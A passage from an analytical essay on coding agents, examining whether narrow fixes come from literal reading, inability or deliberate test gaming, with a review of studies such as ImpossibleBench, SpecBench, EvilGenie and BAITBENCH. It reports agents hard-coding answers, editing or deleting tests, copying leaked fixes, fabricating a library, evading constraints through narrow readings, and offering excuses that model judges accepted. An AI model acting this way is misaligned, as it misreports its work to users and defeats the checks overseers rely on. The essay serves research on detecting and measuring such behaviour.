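That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the Model Spec is a standard that OpenAI wants its models to meet, while Anthropic's guide describes what one model does. OpenAI can want its models to follow the user's intent and still release one that reads literally. It describes GPT-5.5, which is no longer its newest model, as reading prompts literally and thoroughly. On the checker, literal reading might lead an agent to flag only the function the user named, while thoroughness might lead it to make sure all three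 branches flag that function. The patch would have good site coverage for one function but would still miss the other four unknown calls.

OpenAI gives customers advice similar to Anthropic's, asking them to be explicit with coding agents about tests, acceptance criteria (the conditions that finished work must meet), and when to continue or ask for help. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends describing the outcome and letting the model choose how to reach it. A user who follows this advice would have to say what the checker should do with calls in neither table, not just complain about one function.

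Following intent also has risks, because the agent has to guess which calls the user counts as unknown. A wrong guess can do more damage than a single table entry because the change affects many more calls.

### Special-casing and problems with no solution

Special-casing means writing code that recognises particular test inputs or names and returns the expected answer for them. In the checker, an agent could add a line that returns true whenever the name is `load_profile`. That line gives the same answers as patch A on the ten calls, so a literal reader and an agent trying to pass a test can produce patches that behave identically.

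Literal reading and special-casing would lead to different patches if the request and the test involved different functions. If the user complains about `load_profile` but the failing test calls `fetch_token`, an agent that reads the complaint literally adds `load_profile` and leaves the test failing, or at least mentions the mismatch. An agent that special-cases the test adds `fetch_token`. Patch C satisfies both the request and the test.

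Anthropic treats special-casing as a broader problem than literal reading. In the overview, it warns that Claude sometimes focuses on making tests pass at the expense of a more general solution, and it provides a prompt to discourage this. Anthropic names no particular model in the warning, which appears among advice for all sixteen current models. This is weak evidence that the problem affects all of them, since the passage may have stayed on the page through several releases and Anthropic says only that the problem occurs "sometimes".

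System cards come closer to measuring this behavior. Anthropic tests models on coding problems that have no legitimate solution. An honest agent should report that it can't do the task, and one that appears to succeed must have used a workaround. This makes it much easier to tell a trick from a mistake than it is when judging a poor patch. The rates below are taken from a third-party summary, *Reward Hacking*, and first appeared in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April. The second column of figures shows how often each model hacked when the prompt told it not to.

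| Model | No added instruction | With an anti-hacking prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |

According to the summary, Mythos Preview hacked less often than any earlier Claude model. The anti-hacking prompt cut its rate by nearly half, but cut Opus 4.6's by only a sixth. If a model still hacks in one attempt out of five after being explicitly told not to, it probably has not misunderstood what the user wanted.

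The differences between the models may be less reliable than they look, because each rate could come from as few as 40 attempts. All four rates are multiples of 2.5%, and 40 is the smallest number of attempts that could produce them. If each rate does come from 40 attempts, then without the added instruction Opus 4.6 hacked 18 times and Mythos Preview 15 times, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Mythos Preview's drop from 15 hacks to 8 with the instruction would be stronger evidence of a difference, but still not conclusive. If each rate instead comes from several hundred attempts, both differences would be much more convincing.

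These rates don't estimate how often an agent would write patch A, because the checker has an honest solution that takes about one line. Suppose an agent can write patch C in four sessions out of five, and in the fifth it behaves as Mythos Preview did on impossible problems without the added instruction. It would then game the test in 37.5% of the remaining fifth of its sessions, or 7.5% of all sessions. That figure leaves out narrow fixes caused by literal reading, which impossible problems don't measure. It also assumes that an agent struggling with a hard but solvable task acts like one facing an impossible task, which the rates neither support nor contradict.

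*Reward Hacking* also lists problem behaviors without giving rates for them. Some are familiar forms of gaming, such as deleting a failing test instead of fixing the code. Others are closer to over-broad fixes, such as sweeping changes to solve a local problem. In another, models get around explicit constraints by reading them narrowly, which has elements of both literal reading and gaming. For example, a user might tell the agent not to hard-code `load_profile` in the checker. The agent could then put the name in a configuration file that the checker loads, and report that it has complied. It would be following the exact wording in order to avoid the work the user wanted. An evaluator who checks only whether the agent obeyed the wording would miss this.

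Anthropic has also published individual failures in later cards. Its May 2026 card for Opus 4.8 has five examples of the model falling short of human researchers. Anthropic labels three as ignoring a correction, two as skipping an easy check, two as fabrication and one as failing to follow instructions, with some given two labels. Ignored corrections and skipped checks could both lead to narrow fixes, since an agent that tried `fetch_token` after patch A would see that the checker still let it through. But a developer picks examples like these to illustrate kinds of failure, and five examples can't show how common each kind is.

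Outsiders have to trust much of what developers report, because developers choose the tests and seldom publish the tasks. Developers' descriptions of the tests can also be wrong. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The card had described a change to the grading of the BenchCAD benchmark that was not yet in place when the company ran the published tests. The error did not involve special-casing, but readers outside the company could hardly have found it themselves, and the same would be true of a mistake in how the company counts hacks.

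The hack rates also date from April. Anthropic released Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 in the four months after the Mythos Preview card, and its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September. Training changes between models, so the April rates may not apply to the newer ones.

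## Experiments that compare visible cases with hidden ones

Researchers use held-out tests, which the agent doesn't see, to estimate how often it fixes only the example it was given. Smith and colleagues did the same for older repair tools. Developers' guides don't include this estimate. The usual measure, called the gap, is the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate.

Suppose a researcher using the toy checker makes the test for `load_profile` visible and holds back the other nine calls. All four patches pass the visible test. Patch A gets five of the nine held-out calls right, so its gap is 100 − 56 = 44 percentage points. Patches B and D get six right and have gaps of 33 points, while C has no gap. If the researcher held back only the other four unknown calls, A's gap would be 100 points and D's would be zero. The size of a gap depends heavily on which cases the researcher hides.

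A gap doesn't show why the code works better on the cases the agent saw. Misreading, inability and gaming can all produce a gap, just as they can all produce patch A. Held-out tests can also produce one if they check for a requirement nobody stated.

A direct test of the checker problem would give an agent one example and a general rule, then score the agent on the other cases the rule covers. None of the five studies discussed here does exactly this, but one on the LLVM compiler comes close. The other four provide indirect evidence.

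### One reported example and an instruction to generalise

LLVM translates programs into an intermediate language and improves them in many passes. One pass, InstCombine, replaces short instruction sequences with more efficient ones that give the same result. When it misses an opportunity, developers usually report a single example of the code before and after the improvement, and whoever fixes the problem has to turn that example into a rule.

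In *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (2026), Xu, Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark called PeepholeBench from 19 such fixes. The agent received the code from before the human fix, the issue text, the example where one was available, and parts of LLVM's contributor guide. Its instructions were to generalise the optimization and write its own tests.

In one issue, the compiler shifted 4 right by `x` places and kept only the lowest bit. Since 4 is 100 in binary, that bit is 1 only when `x` is 2, so the compiler could check whether `x` equals 2 instead. The same kind of check works for every power of two. The developer who fixed the issue also covered numbers such as 15, which is 1111 in binary. The lowest bit after the shift is 1 until `x` reaches 4, so the check becomes `x < 4`.

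A patch from Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, handled powers of two but not numbers like 15. It went well beyond the number in the report, but for ordinary right shifts of eight-bit numbers, it covered only eight of the 15 constants that the human developer's rule covers.

To score the patches on more cases, the researchers automatically varied the constants, types and operators in the tests that came with each human fix, producing 18,673 test programs. A verifier checked that each optimized program still behaved correctly, and another tool estimated how efficiently it would run. Each model attempted each task three times.

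The table shows the share of test programs that each patch improved. The third column is that share minus the programs that only the agent improved, divided by the human patch's share of 16.4%. It is a rough measure of input coverage, with the human patch as the standard.

| Model | Programs improved | Share of human improvements matched | Tasks with a patch narrower than the human one (of 19) |
|---|---|---|---|
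| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.0% | 51% | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.5% | 78% | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.0% | 51% | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8.8% | 47% | 13 |

The most common failure Xu and colleagues found was under-generalisation, where a patch is correct but applies under tighter conditions than the human one or misses some patterns. They found it in 13 of 19 tasks, counting a task if any failure in their sample, from any of a model's three attempts, showed the problem. The figure counts tasks, so it doesn't give the share of patches that were too narrow.

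They also describe the agents as overfitting to the reported instance, which is too strong for the Codex patch, since it implements a real rule but doesn't extend it far enough. The averages could combine some patches that cover everything with others that cover very little. Depending on the model, 19% to 28% of attempts produced a patch that was valid on every test program and did no worse than the human patch on any of them.

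The study's main weakness as a test of narrow fixes is that the issue gives an example without stating how far the rule should extend. The human patch defines the scope afterwards, and that scope isn't always the widest sensible one. In a task about merging comparisons of decimal numbers, several agents covered a family of comparisons that the human developer had left out. The study also had no version without the instruction to generalise, so its results show that the instruction doesn't reliably produce a general fix, but not how much it helps.

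### How large the gap gets

The SWE-bench study by Ahmed and colleagues tests patches for ordinary bug reports, whereas the PeepholeBench agents had to infer a rule. The study used 449 issues from Python projects. For each issue, one system wrote a patch and another wrote a test from the same description, both using the same language model. The model-written test was the visible test, and the project's own tests were held out.

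Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches for 229 issues passed the visible test, but 50 of them (21.8%) failed the project's tests. With GPT-4o, 58 of 176 (33.0%) failed. The researchers counted only patches that passed the visible test, so these percentages are also the gaps between the pass rates on the visible test and on the project's tests. Both models are several generations old.

If a patch failed the visible test, a second program let the model revise the code or the test for up to 15 rounds. Claude then passed the visible test on 22 more issues, but 14 of those 22 patches (64%) failed the held-out tests, a much higher rate than 21.8%. However, the program ran only on issues where the first attempt had failed, so those issues were probably harder.

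One of these cases began with a single example, like the complaint about `load_profile`. Django's admin pages displayed a JSON value such as `{"foo": "bar"}` with single quotes, as Python prints it. The model-written test checked only that value, and Claude's revised patch passed it by converting values to JSON. The project's test also included a Python dictionary that JSON can't represent, and required the page to show it in Python's notation. The patch displayed the placeholder for an empty field instead.

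Larger tasks give agents more chances to make such omissions. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) has 30 tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification and visible tests that each exercise one feature. The held-out tests combine features. For a database, the visible tests might separately check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, while a held-out test does all three in one query.

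The researchers ran Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and the open-source agent OpenCode with several other models. An outer program repeatedly asked the agent for improvements and decided which version to develop further. In most settings, agents came close to a perfect score on the visible tests. Claude Code's gap between visible and hidden tests was still 43 to 48 points, depending on how the outer program chose versions.

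SpecBench's best-known result is that the gap grows by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size. The detailed analysis puts the increase at 27 points, and that figure describes the worst tenth of runs, not a typical run. Code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000, so code size is a better guide to how large the gap can get than to how large it will usually be. Even the smallest of these tasks is far larger than changing one default in a checker.

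*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found the widest gaps when it asked coding agents to build or modify other agents. Ten Creation tasks start from an empty folder, ten Editing tasks add features to an existing agent, and five Optimization tasks involve trying to raise a working agent's score. In the Creation and Editing tasks, the coding agent sees two example cases and a long written requirement. Six hidden cases then test the finished agent, including on parts of the requirement that the examples leave out.

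Five models worked on every task through Codex. Eleven of the 50 Creation runs scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible cases but averaged 9.9 on the held-out ones. The researchers also read the code and the records of how the agents wrote it, and found code fitted to the visible cases in 14 of the 25 Optimization runs and in 13 of the 33 Editing runs that delivered anything.

Some of that code resembles patch B. On a set of office tasks called PinchBench, two DeepSeek models wrote routines triggered by keywords from the visible task categories. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's version gained 59.4 points on the visible tasks and lost 15.1 on the held-out ones. The task prohibited hard-coding the visible cases, although a routine for a whole category arguably doesn't break that rule.

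### Whether a gap means gaming

Zhao and colleagues call every positive gap reward hacking, and the label fits their most extreme example. When asked to write a C compiler, Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its program looked up each input in the table and returned the stored result. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

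Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The outer program chose the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. A team that automatically keeps the version with the best visible score can therefore discard a genuine solution.

Such exploits were rare, though. A more common failure was building each feature separately. One agent's database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues say the agent was not deliberately hacking. This is a clear case of test overfitting, but the gap alone is no reason to call it specification gaming. Experiments such as EvilGenie and ImpossibleBench, which offer the agent a shortcut, test for specification gaming more directly.

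Some gaps come from a lack of ability. SpecBench includes a reference program for each task that passes both sets of tests. This proves that the task is possible, but not that a given agent can do it. SpecBench therefore added tests of combined features to the visible set. If agents had only lacked a reason to make features work together, the gap should have shrunk.

On the SQL database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9. That task has only 11 held-out tests, so the drop amounts to about three tests. The gap rose by 25 points on the C compiler task and barely changed on several others. The extra tests seem to help when the agent can do the work but hasn't noticed that it needs to, and they seem to do little when the work is too hard.

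Ordinary bugs can also produce a gap when the held-out tests are more demanding. If each feature works 95% of the time, a held-out test that needs three of them will pass about 0.95³, or 86%, of the time. That is nine points lower than a visible test that needs only one, without any tailoring to the visible tests. Such bugs can't explain the gap for the database that passed every visible test. The missing connection between its features is a much better explanation.

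Many of the products behind AgentSWE's gaps didn't run. Of the 270 Creation executions with a recorded trace, 157 failed before grading, nearly all because of an error or a timeout, and scored zero. Almost half of these failures were crashes within a second, mostly in agents built by Qwen3.6, the weakest of the five models. The average Creation score was 11.2, so the executions that reached grading must have averaged about 27. These failures therefore account for much of the shortfall, but the products that ran still did badly. These figures cover all the Creation runs, not just the eleven with high visible scores.

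The Editing tasks also provide some evidence of inability. In eight of ten DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs, the agent received feedback during development about a requirement that its final version still violated on held-out cases, so clearer wording would probably not have been enough.

In the Optimization tasks, the chosen versions gained 13.1 points on visible cases and only 1.8 on held-out ones. Luck also widened this gap, because Wang and colleagues chose the best of up to five versions by visible score, and in 19 of 25 runs the winner led by at most one solved case. The best of several noisy scores is usually too high, even if the code wasn't fitted to the cases.

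#### Examples that clarify a vague request

A model can use visible tests to work out what the user wants as well as how to score well. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui, 2025) varied how many tests the model saw and whether the prompt forbade using them. The study gave 148 difficult Python tasks to five small models. The models wrote code directly from a prompt and weren't working as agents. The table shows how often a single attempt passed the complete test suite.

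| Tests in the prompt | Qwen2.5-Coder | Phi-4 | OpenCoder | Ministral | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 23.6% | 17.6% | 15.5% | 24.4% |
| About half | 41.2% | 42.6% | 29.7% | 29.1% | 39.5% |
| About half, use forbidden | 40.5% | 39.9% | 31.1% | 27.0% | 37.8% |
| All | 50.7% | 54.7% | 37.8% | 37.2% | 49.2% |
| All, use forbidden | 50.0% | 56.8% | 38.5% | 37.8% | 52.4% |

Seeing half the tests raised the pass rate by 12 to 19 percentage points. A program that only recognised the visible inputs would have failed the hidden half, so the visible tests must have helped with cases the model couldn't see. The experiment used the shorter of two available task descriptions, and the tests probably supplied details that this description left out, such as the expected answer format. Some failures without tests were therefore likely due to a vague request.

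Showing all the tests added another 8 to 12 points. Some of that gain could come from code fitted to the newly visible tests, and some from further clarification. The researchers don't report separate results for the visible and hidden halves, so their figures can't separate the two effects.

Because the ban hardly changed the pass rates, Ben Sghaier and colleagues conclude that the models routinely override it. But the ban did change the code. When Phi-4 saw half the tests, its code differed from the version it wrote without tests by an average of 39 lines, compared with only 16 under the ban. A model that has read a test can't easily set aside what it learned about the task, so a higher pass rate doesn't prove that it deliberately disobeyed.

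Visible examples also help agents, so hiding all of them to prevent overfitting can make the product worse. In a separate AgentSWE experiment, Codex with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash built a PDF translator and a tool that turns documents into slides. Going from no visible cases to two raised the average held-out score by 34.3 points for the translator and 29.3 for the slide tool. Going from two to four brought no further gain for the translator and lowered the slide tool's average from 33.5 to 15.2, though with only three runs in each condition, that drop could be chance.

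#### Held-out tests that ask for more

A held-out test is fair only if the agent could have known about the requirement it checks. The SWE-bench study doesn't separate failures caused by bad patches from those caused by poor visible tests. The visible tests may have been partly at fault, since they ran a median of under 80% of the changed lines in patches that later failed the held-out tests, compared with 100% in patches that passed both sets.

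SpecBench states that its held-out tests add nothing to the written specification, but a case study in the paper shows why the gap between visible and held-out scores needs more careful interpretation. Claude Opus 4.6 had written a C compiler under human supervision, using more than 900 GCC test programs and never working against SpecBench's tests. The compiler still passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points.

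Fitting the code to SpecBench's visible tests can't explain this gap. Almost all the failures were on invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, such as one that calls a function with too many arguments. Rejecting invalid programs is a different requirement from making valid features work together. The GCC collection hadn't tested whether the compiler rejected them, but 61 of SpecBench's 299 held-out tests did.

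Another 150 of the held-out tests came from the same GCC collection, which the compiler already passed in full. If it passed all 150, it passed only about 66% of the other held-out tests, and its gap on those was about 31 points. For comparison, the median gap was 55 points when autonomous agents did this task with one of the search methods. A sizeable part of that 55-point gap may therefore reflect what the held-out tests cover rather than anything the agents did to raise their visible scores.

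### Stronger and weaker models

SpecBench found a smaller gap between visible and held-out test scores in models that did better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Visible scores were nearly the same across models, but weaker models scored much lower on the held-out tests. Even the strongest models had a gap. This pattern fits a lack of ability better than deliberate gaming of the tests, although weak models may also take shortcuts more often because they can't solve the task properly. The SWE-bench results suggest the same, but they cover only two models.

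In the LLVM study, GPT-5.4 wrote only slightly broader fixes than the weaker GPT-5.4 mini, matching 51% of the human improvements compared with 47%. Gemini 3 Flash, from Google's lighter range, matched far more than either. The models differed more in correctness. GPT-5.4 mini made rewrites that changed a program's meaning on seven tasks, GPT-5.4 on five, Gemini 3 Flash on four and Sonnet 4.6 on none. A model can write narrow rules and still get them wrong, so caution doesn't explain all the narrow patches.

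AgentSWE shows no clear order among the stronger models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 19.1 on the held-out Creation cases, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 13.7 and GPT-5.5 at 5.8. Scores can vary more between runs of the same model than between models. GPT-5.6 Sol worked on the same Editing task three times under the same conditions and produced versions that scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. The main comparison used one run per model and task, so its small differences between models aren't reliable.

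None of these studies compares the same model before and after training on tests, so they can't show whether such training makes narrow fixes more common or makes them rarer by improving the model's skill.

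## Experiments that put a shortcut within reach

Some researchers have tried to tell gaming from honest mistakes by building tasks in which an agent can pass the check without following the rule, and recording what the agent did.

### Tests that contradict the specification

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, took coding tasks with written specifications and had a language model alter the tests so that no correct program could pass. In the one-off version, a single test expects a wrong value. In the conflicting version, the tests require two different results for the same input. The prompt instructs the agent to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is wrong. Because correct code fails these tests and honest mistakes should fail them too, Zhong and colleagues count every pass as cheating.

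Anthropic's coding problems with no legitimate solution follow the same principle, but Zhong and colleagues published their tasks and tested models from several developers. They used 103 contest problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 bug reports from SWE-bench, each in both versions. For the bug reports, they discarded any altered test that the official fix or an empty patch could pass. They had no standard solutions for the contest problems, so some of those may not be impossible.

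GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off bug reports but only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. It passed 54% of the conflicting bug reports, while Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. All three models are now several releases old. On the conflicting reports, Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 often left the tests alone and wrote code that treated the tested cases specially.

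That difference affects how to interpret the rates. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) object that many of these "cheats" correct a wrong test, which a user might welcome. In one of Zhong and colleagues' transcripts, Claude Sonnet 3.7 changed a faulty test back to what the specification required. The model disobeyed an instruction, but its code could still have been a general fix.

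The wording of the prompt strongly affected how often models cheated on the contest problems. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the conflicting version, all prohibiting edits to the tests. Under the two loosest, GPT-5 and o3 each cheated on more than 85% of problems. Under the strictest, which included an instruction to stop and report flawed tests instead of tailoring code to them, the rates fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. Wording mattered less on the bug reports, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66% and Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.

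Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the agents then solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only maintained scores on those tasks and stopped agents from editing the tests, though they could still write special cases. On the conflicting bug reports, letting agents flag a task for a human and end the session reduced cheating by OpenAI's models more than changing the prompt's wording did. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Opus 4.1's changed much less.

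### Solvable problems with editable tests

An agent that cheats when no honest solution exists might not cheat when one does. Gabor and colleagues gave agents 154 hard contest problems, nearly all solvable. Each agent worked in a folder containing the visible tests and the script that ran them, and could edit both. The researchers held back up to ten more tests for each problem.

They distinguish hard-coding and test editing, which they call reward hacking, from heuristic solutions, which have some structure and work on many cases without solving the problem. For example, a heuristic solution might compute the answer properly for small inputs and return a fixed value for large ones. Patch B in the toy checker, which flags names starting with `load_`, is also a heuristic solution.

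The table covers the 145 problems whose tests were fair. Codex ran GPT-5, Claude Code ran Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI ran Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Outcome | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the problem honestly | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Tried honestly but failed | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Hard-coded test cases | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Heuristic solution | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
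| Changed the test files | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Deleted the test files | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

Claude Code hard-coded answers to three problems and wrote heuristic solutions to 30. Most of those 30 failed even the visible tests, so if Claude Code was trying to game the tests, it usually failed. An agent with ten minutes for a hard problem may just submit its best partial answer. A study that counted only blatant cheating would have missed most of Claude Code's narrow solutions.

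The other nine problems had tests that rejected valid answers or violated the problem statement. Codex hard-coded answers to four of them, Claude Code to three and Gemini CLI to two. Nine problems are too few for precise rates, but the contrast with the fair problems is large. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models hard-code more readily when the expected answer is a valid alternative than when it is wrong, as in ImpossibleBench.

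#### How well the detectors agreed with people

Held-out tests flagged some honest mistakes as gaming. Across all 154 problems, 14 submissions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. On review, seven were reward hacking, three were heuristic solutions, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an edge case. The held-out tests also failed to catch three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions, which passed every test.

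A language model did better when given the problem and the final code and asked to classify the approach. GPT-5 in this role raised one false alarm on the fair problems and missed none of the known cases. With the nine unfair problems included, it missed two of the 12 cases that human reviewers had confirmed among the Codex and Claude Code submissions. The reviewers mainly examined submissions that some detector had flagged and spot-checked the rest, so they could have overlooked a case that every detector missed.

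Most of the detected changes to test files were cleanup. Gemini CLI deleted the test script after its solutions had passed. It edited the script only once, and its solution that time was correct anyway.

Model judges have more trouble detecting cheating in larger codebases. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models look for cheating in the study's transcripts. They caught 86% to 89% of it on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on bug reports. In one missed case, the task was to make Django stop relying on an outdated option name, but the altered test expected that name to take priority. Opus 4.1 gave it priority and called this backward compatibility, and the judge accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

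### Longer tasks, where the honest route takes more work

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives the agent tasks such as building a data pipeline or tracing a fault through server logs. Each task has six steps and an honest solution. The workspace contains information the agent isn't supposed to need, and some checks accept less than the task asks for. Thaman says these weaknesses match common evaluation practice and that he added none on purpose. Fixed rules classify the agent's logged actions, and a separate grader decides whether the output is right. A run can therefore count as an exploit even when its answer is correct, and an honest failure isn't counted as one.

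Exploit rates across 13 models ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with o3 at 11.8%. A manual check of 50 flagged runs found three false alarms, and a check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits. Special-casing was only one of six exploit categories. More than half the exploits involved skipping required steps or taking answers from nearby files, behaviors that have little to do with how widely a fix applies.

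Thaman also made harder variants that kept the same shortcuts but took more work to solve honestly. A successful honest run needed a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. Every model's exploit rate rose, to 19.6% for o3 and 22.3% for R1-Zero. The two Claude models that had been at zero reached 1.8% and 1.2%, though neither rise is statistically significant by itself. Tightening the checks and limiting file access cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no loss of successful runs.

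Unlike Thaman, ImpossibleBench found more cheating on tasks that were easier in their original form. But the two studies count cheating differently. ImpossibleBench counts it only when the agent passes the whole test suite, which is harder in a difficult codebase, while Thaman counts an exploit whether or not the agent ends up with a correct answer.

His comparison of two DeepSeek models comes closest here to testing the effect of training. DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share an architecture and pretraining, but R1-Zero was then trained with reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model, while V3's later training relied mainly on example answers. V3 used exploits 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%. That fits the idea that rewarding passed checks encourages shortcuts, but the models differ in their whole later training, and exploits aren't the same as narrow fixes.

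The exact percentages also need caution. Each task family has 60 scored steps (ten instances of six steps), so a single exploit would be 1.7%. Thaman reports rates between 0.4% and 0.8% for V3 in every family, which that sample can't produce. The percentages may come from a larger count or a weighting that he doesn't describe alongside them. This matters less for a gap as wide as 0.6% against 13.9% than for the small differences between models.

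### Copying the official fix

SWE-Bench Pro is a set of 731 programming tasks from public repositories, so finished solutions to many of them are online. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that a frontier model copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still passed 237 of those tasks. It could apparently solve about two-thirds of them without downloading the answer, although it may have remembered some fixes from training.

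In September 2026, Zheng and colleagues published *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, a separate repair of the benchmark. They blocked a list of code-hosting sites, hid leftover test files and corrected 102 tasks. Dan and colleagues report that with the leaks blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes. The net loss of 171 passes suggests that leaked answers had raised the model's score considerably, but it doesn't measure how often the model copied deliberately, since some results would change between any two runs.

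Newer models still look for answers, though less often in some cases. Dan and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 on 642 repaired tasks with network access. It contacted code-hosting sites in 32 runs (5.0%) and downloaded the task's own repository in 25 of them. Without network access, it solved 99.4% of the tasks, so it rarely needed outside help. When a software library was missing, a few agents, including Opus 5, fabricated one. The researchers caught this by grading each patch in a clean copy of the environment.

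In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) removed the answers beforehand and counted models' attempts to find them. Nine models attempted 20 tasks from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM three times each, without a network connection or any later project history. Nearly every model searched for the official fix or hidden tests. The searches were concentrated in tasks whose results varied most between runs, and Gui treats that variation as a sign of difficulty. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, whose only flagged action came in a task about a broken build, and Gui considers that action ordinary engineering in this context. The study included no GPT models.

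Copying the official fix is gaming, but the result isn't necessarily narrow. If the checker's maintainers had already published patch C, an agent that copied it would cover all five unknown calls. In one of Gui's runs, GLM-5.3 Flash searched for the official fix, found nothing, and then worked out a fix from the code. We can't tell from a high rate of searching what an agent writes when the search fails.

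### Whether agents know the shortcut is unwanted

An agent can notice a shortcut without realising that the user would object to it. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) studied this in *BAITBENCH*, using machine-learning tasks instead of bug fixes. In one task, each row of data comes from a source, such as a user or device, and the same sources appear in the training data and the public test data. The agent can learn a relationship that carries over to new sources, or it can look up what each familiar source did before. The lookup scores well on the public test but fails on new sources, much as patch A works only for `load_profile`.

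Across three tasks and seven agents, the judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. A third judge, from a different model family than any of the agents, classified 59.5% that way. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%. Half the runs included a rule against such shortcuts, which lowered the average rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of that drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%.

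Six of the seven agents showed awareness of the problem in at least 88% of their hacking runs, either by naming the shortcut or by questioning the method. Only questioning the method is good evidence that an agent doubted its answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro questioned the shortcut's validity in 1.1% of its hacking runs and presented it as a successful strategy in 77.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 34.7% of its hacking runs and still submitted the solution.

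Without the added rule, DeepSeek's view is defensible. The prompt asked for the best score on a test set full of familiar sources, and looking up their history makes sense if later data will include the same sources. The 57.1% also includes hacking that may have been unintentional, because Prasad and colleagues told their judges to count solutions that reached the wrong goal through ordinary optimisation. The 54.0% under the explicit rule is harder to defend.

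The reasoning in Thaman's runs is similar. Among models that show their reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit rationale, usually that the shortcut was quicker or more practical. The agents described what they were doing as normal problem-solving. Reasoning text can leave out what drove a choice, so the lack of a rationale in the other 28% doesn't show that those exploits were unintentional.

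In ImpossibleBench, GPT-5's rate of working around contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9% when it could flag them instead. An agent can flag a contradictory test only if it has noticed something wrong, so the drop suggests that GPT-5 could recognise most of the conflicts it would otherwise have worked around. However, the result also supports an objection to the whole design. The prompt already told the agent to stop, but the program around it kept the session going and returned the failed tests, so some of the 54% may reflect that pressure more than a settled preference for passing.

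This objection applies to the other studies as well, since they let agents edit the tests or find the answers. It makes their rates less reliable as forecasts for everyday work, where a user may accept a report that the test is wrong. But agents will meet unfair tests on real projects too. Dan and colleagues found 141 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, nearly a fifth of the set, where the tests required something that the instructions never mentioned.

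In the May 2026 version of their study, which added Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Gabor and colleagues found no significant change in gaming rates over time across developers, though rates fell among Anthropic's reasoning models. They caution that newer models solve more of these problems honestly, so gaming may now occur on harder tasks instead.

### From cheating rates to ordinary bug fixes

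Suppose the toy checker's test suite wrongly treats `fetch_token` as safe. An agent writes patch C, sees the test fail, and adds an exception for that name. ImpossibleBench would rightly count this as cheating, because the user's rule covers `fetch_token`. But the patch still handles four of the five unknown calls and nine of the ten calls overall. Without the faulty test, the agent would have had no reason to add the exception and would have delivered the general fix.

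A model that reads instructions literally and returns patch A doesn't touch tests or look for leaked answers, so it would score zero on every measure of gaming. Claude Opus 4.8 may come close to this, since Anthropic describes it as a literal reader and Gui saw it do almost no searching.

None of these studies gives the same agents both a shortcut test and an ordinary bug with one example, so none measures how closely gaming tests is linked to narrow fixes. There are hints that the link is weak. On the fair problems, Claude Code produced ten times as many heuristic solutions as hard-coded ones, and Zhao and colleagues trace the failures in SpecBench mainly to features built in isolation, not to manipulated tests. Gaming should cause the most narrow fixes when the general fix is hard to write and one visible test decides whether the agent can stop. Changing one default in a checker is easy,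 so an agent that returns patch A there has more likely misread the request than gamed the test.

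## Whether agents find every place a pattern occurs

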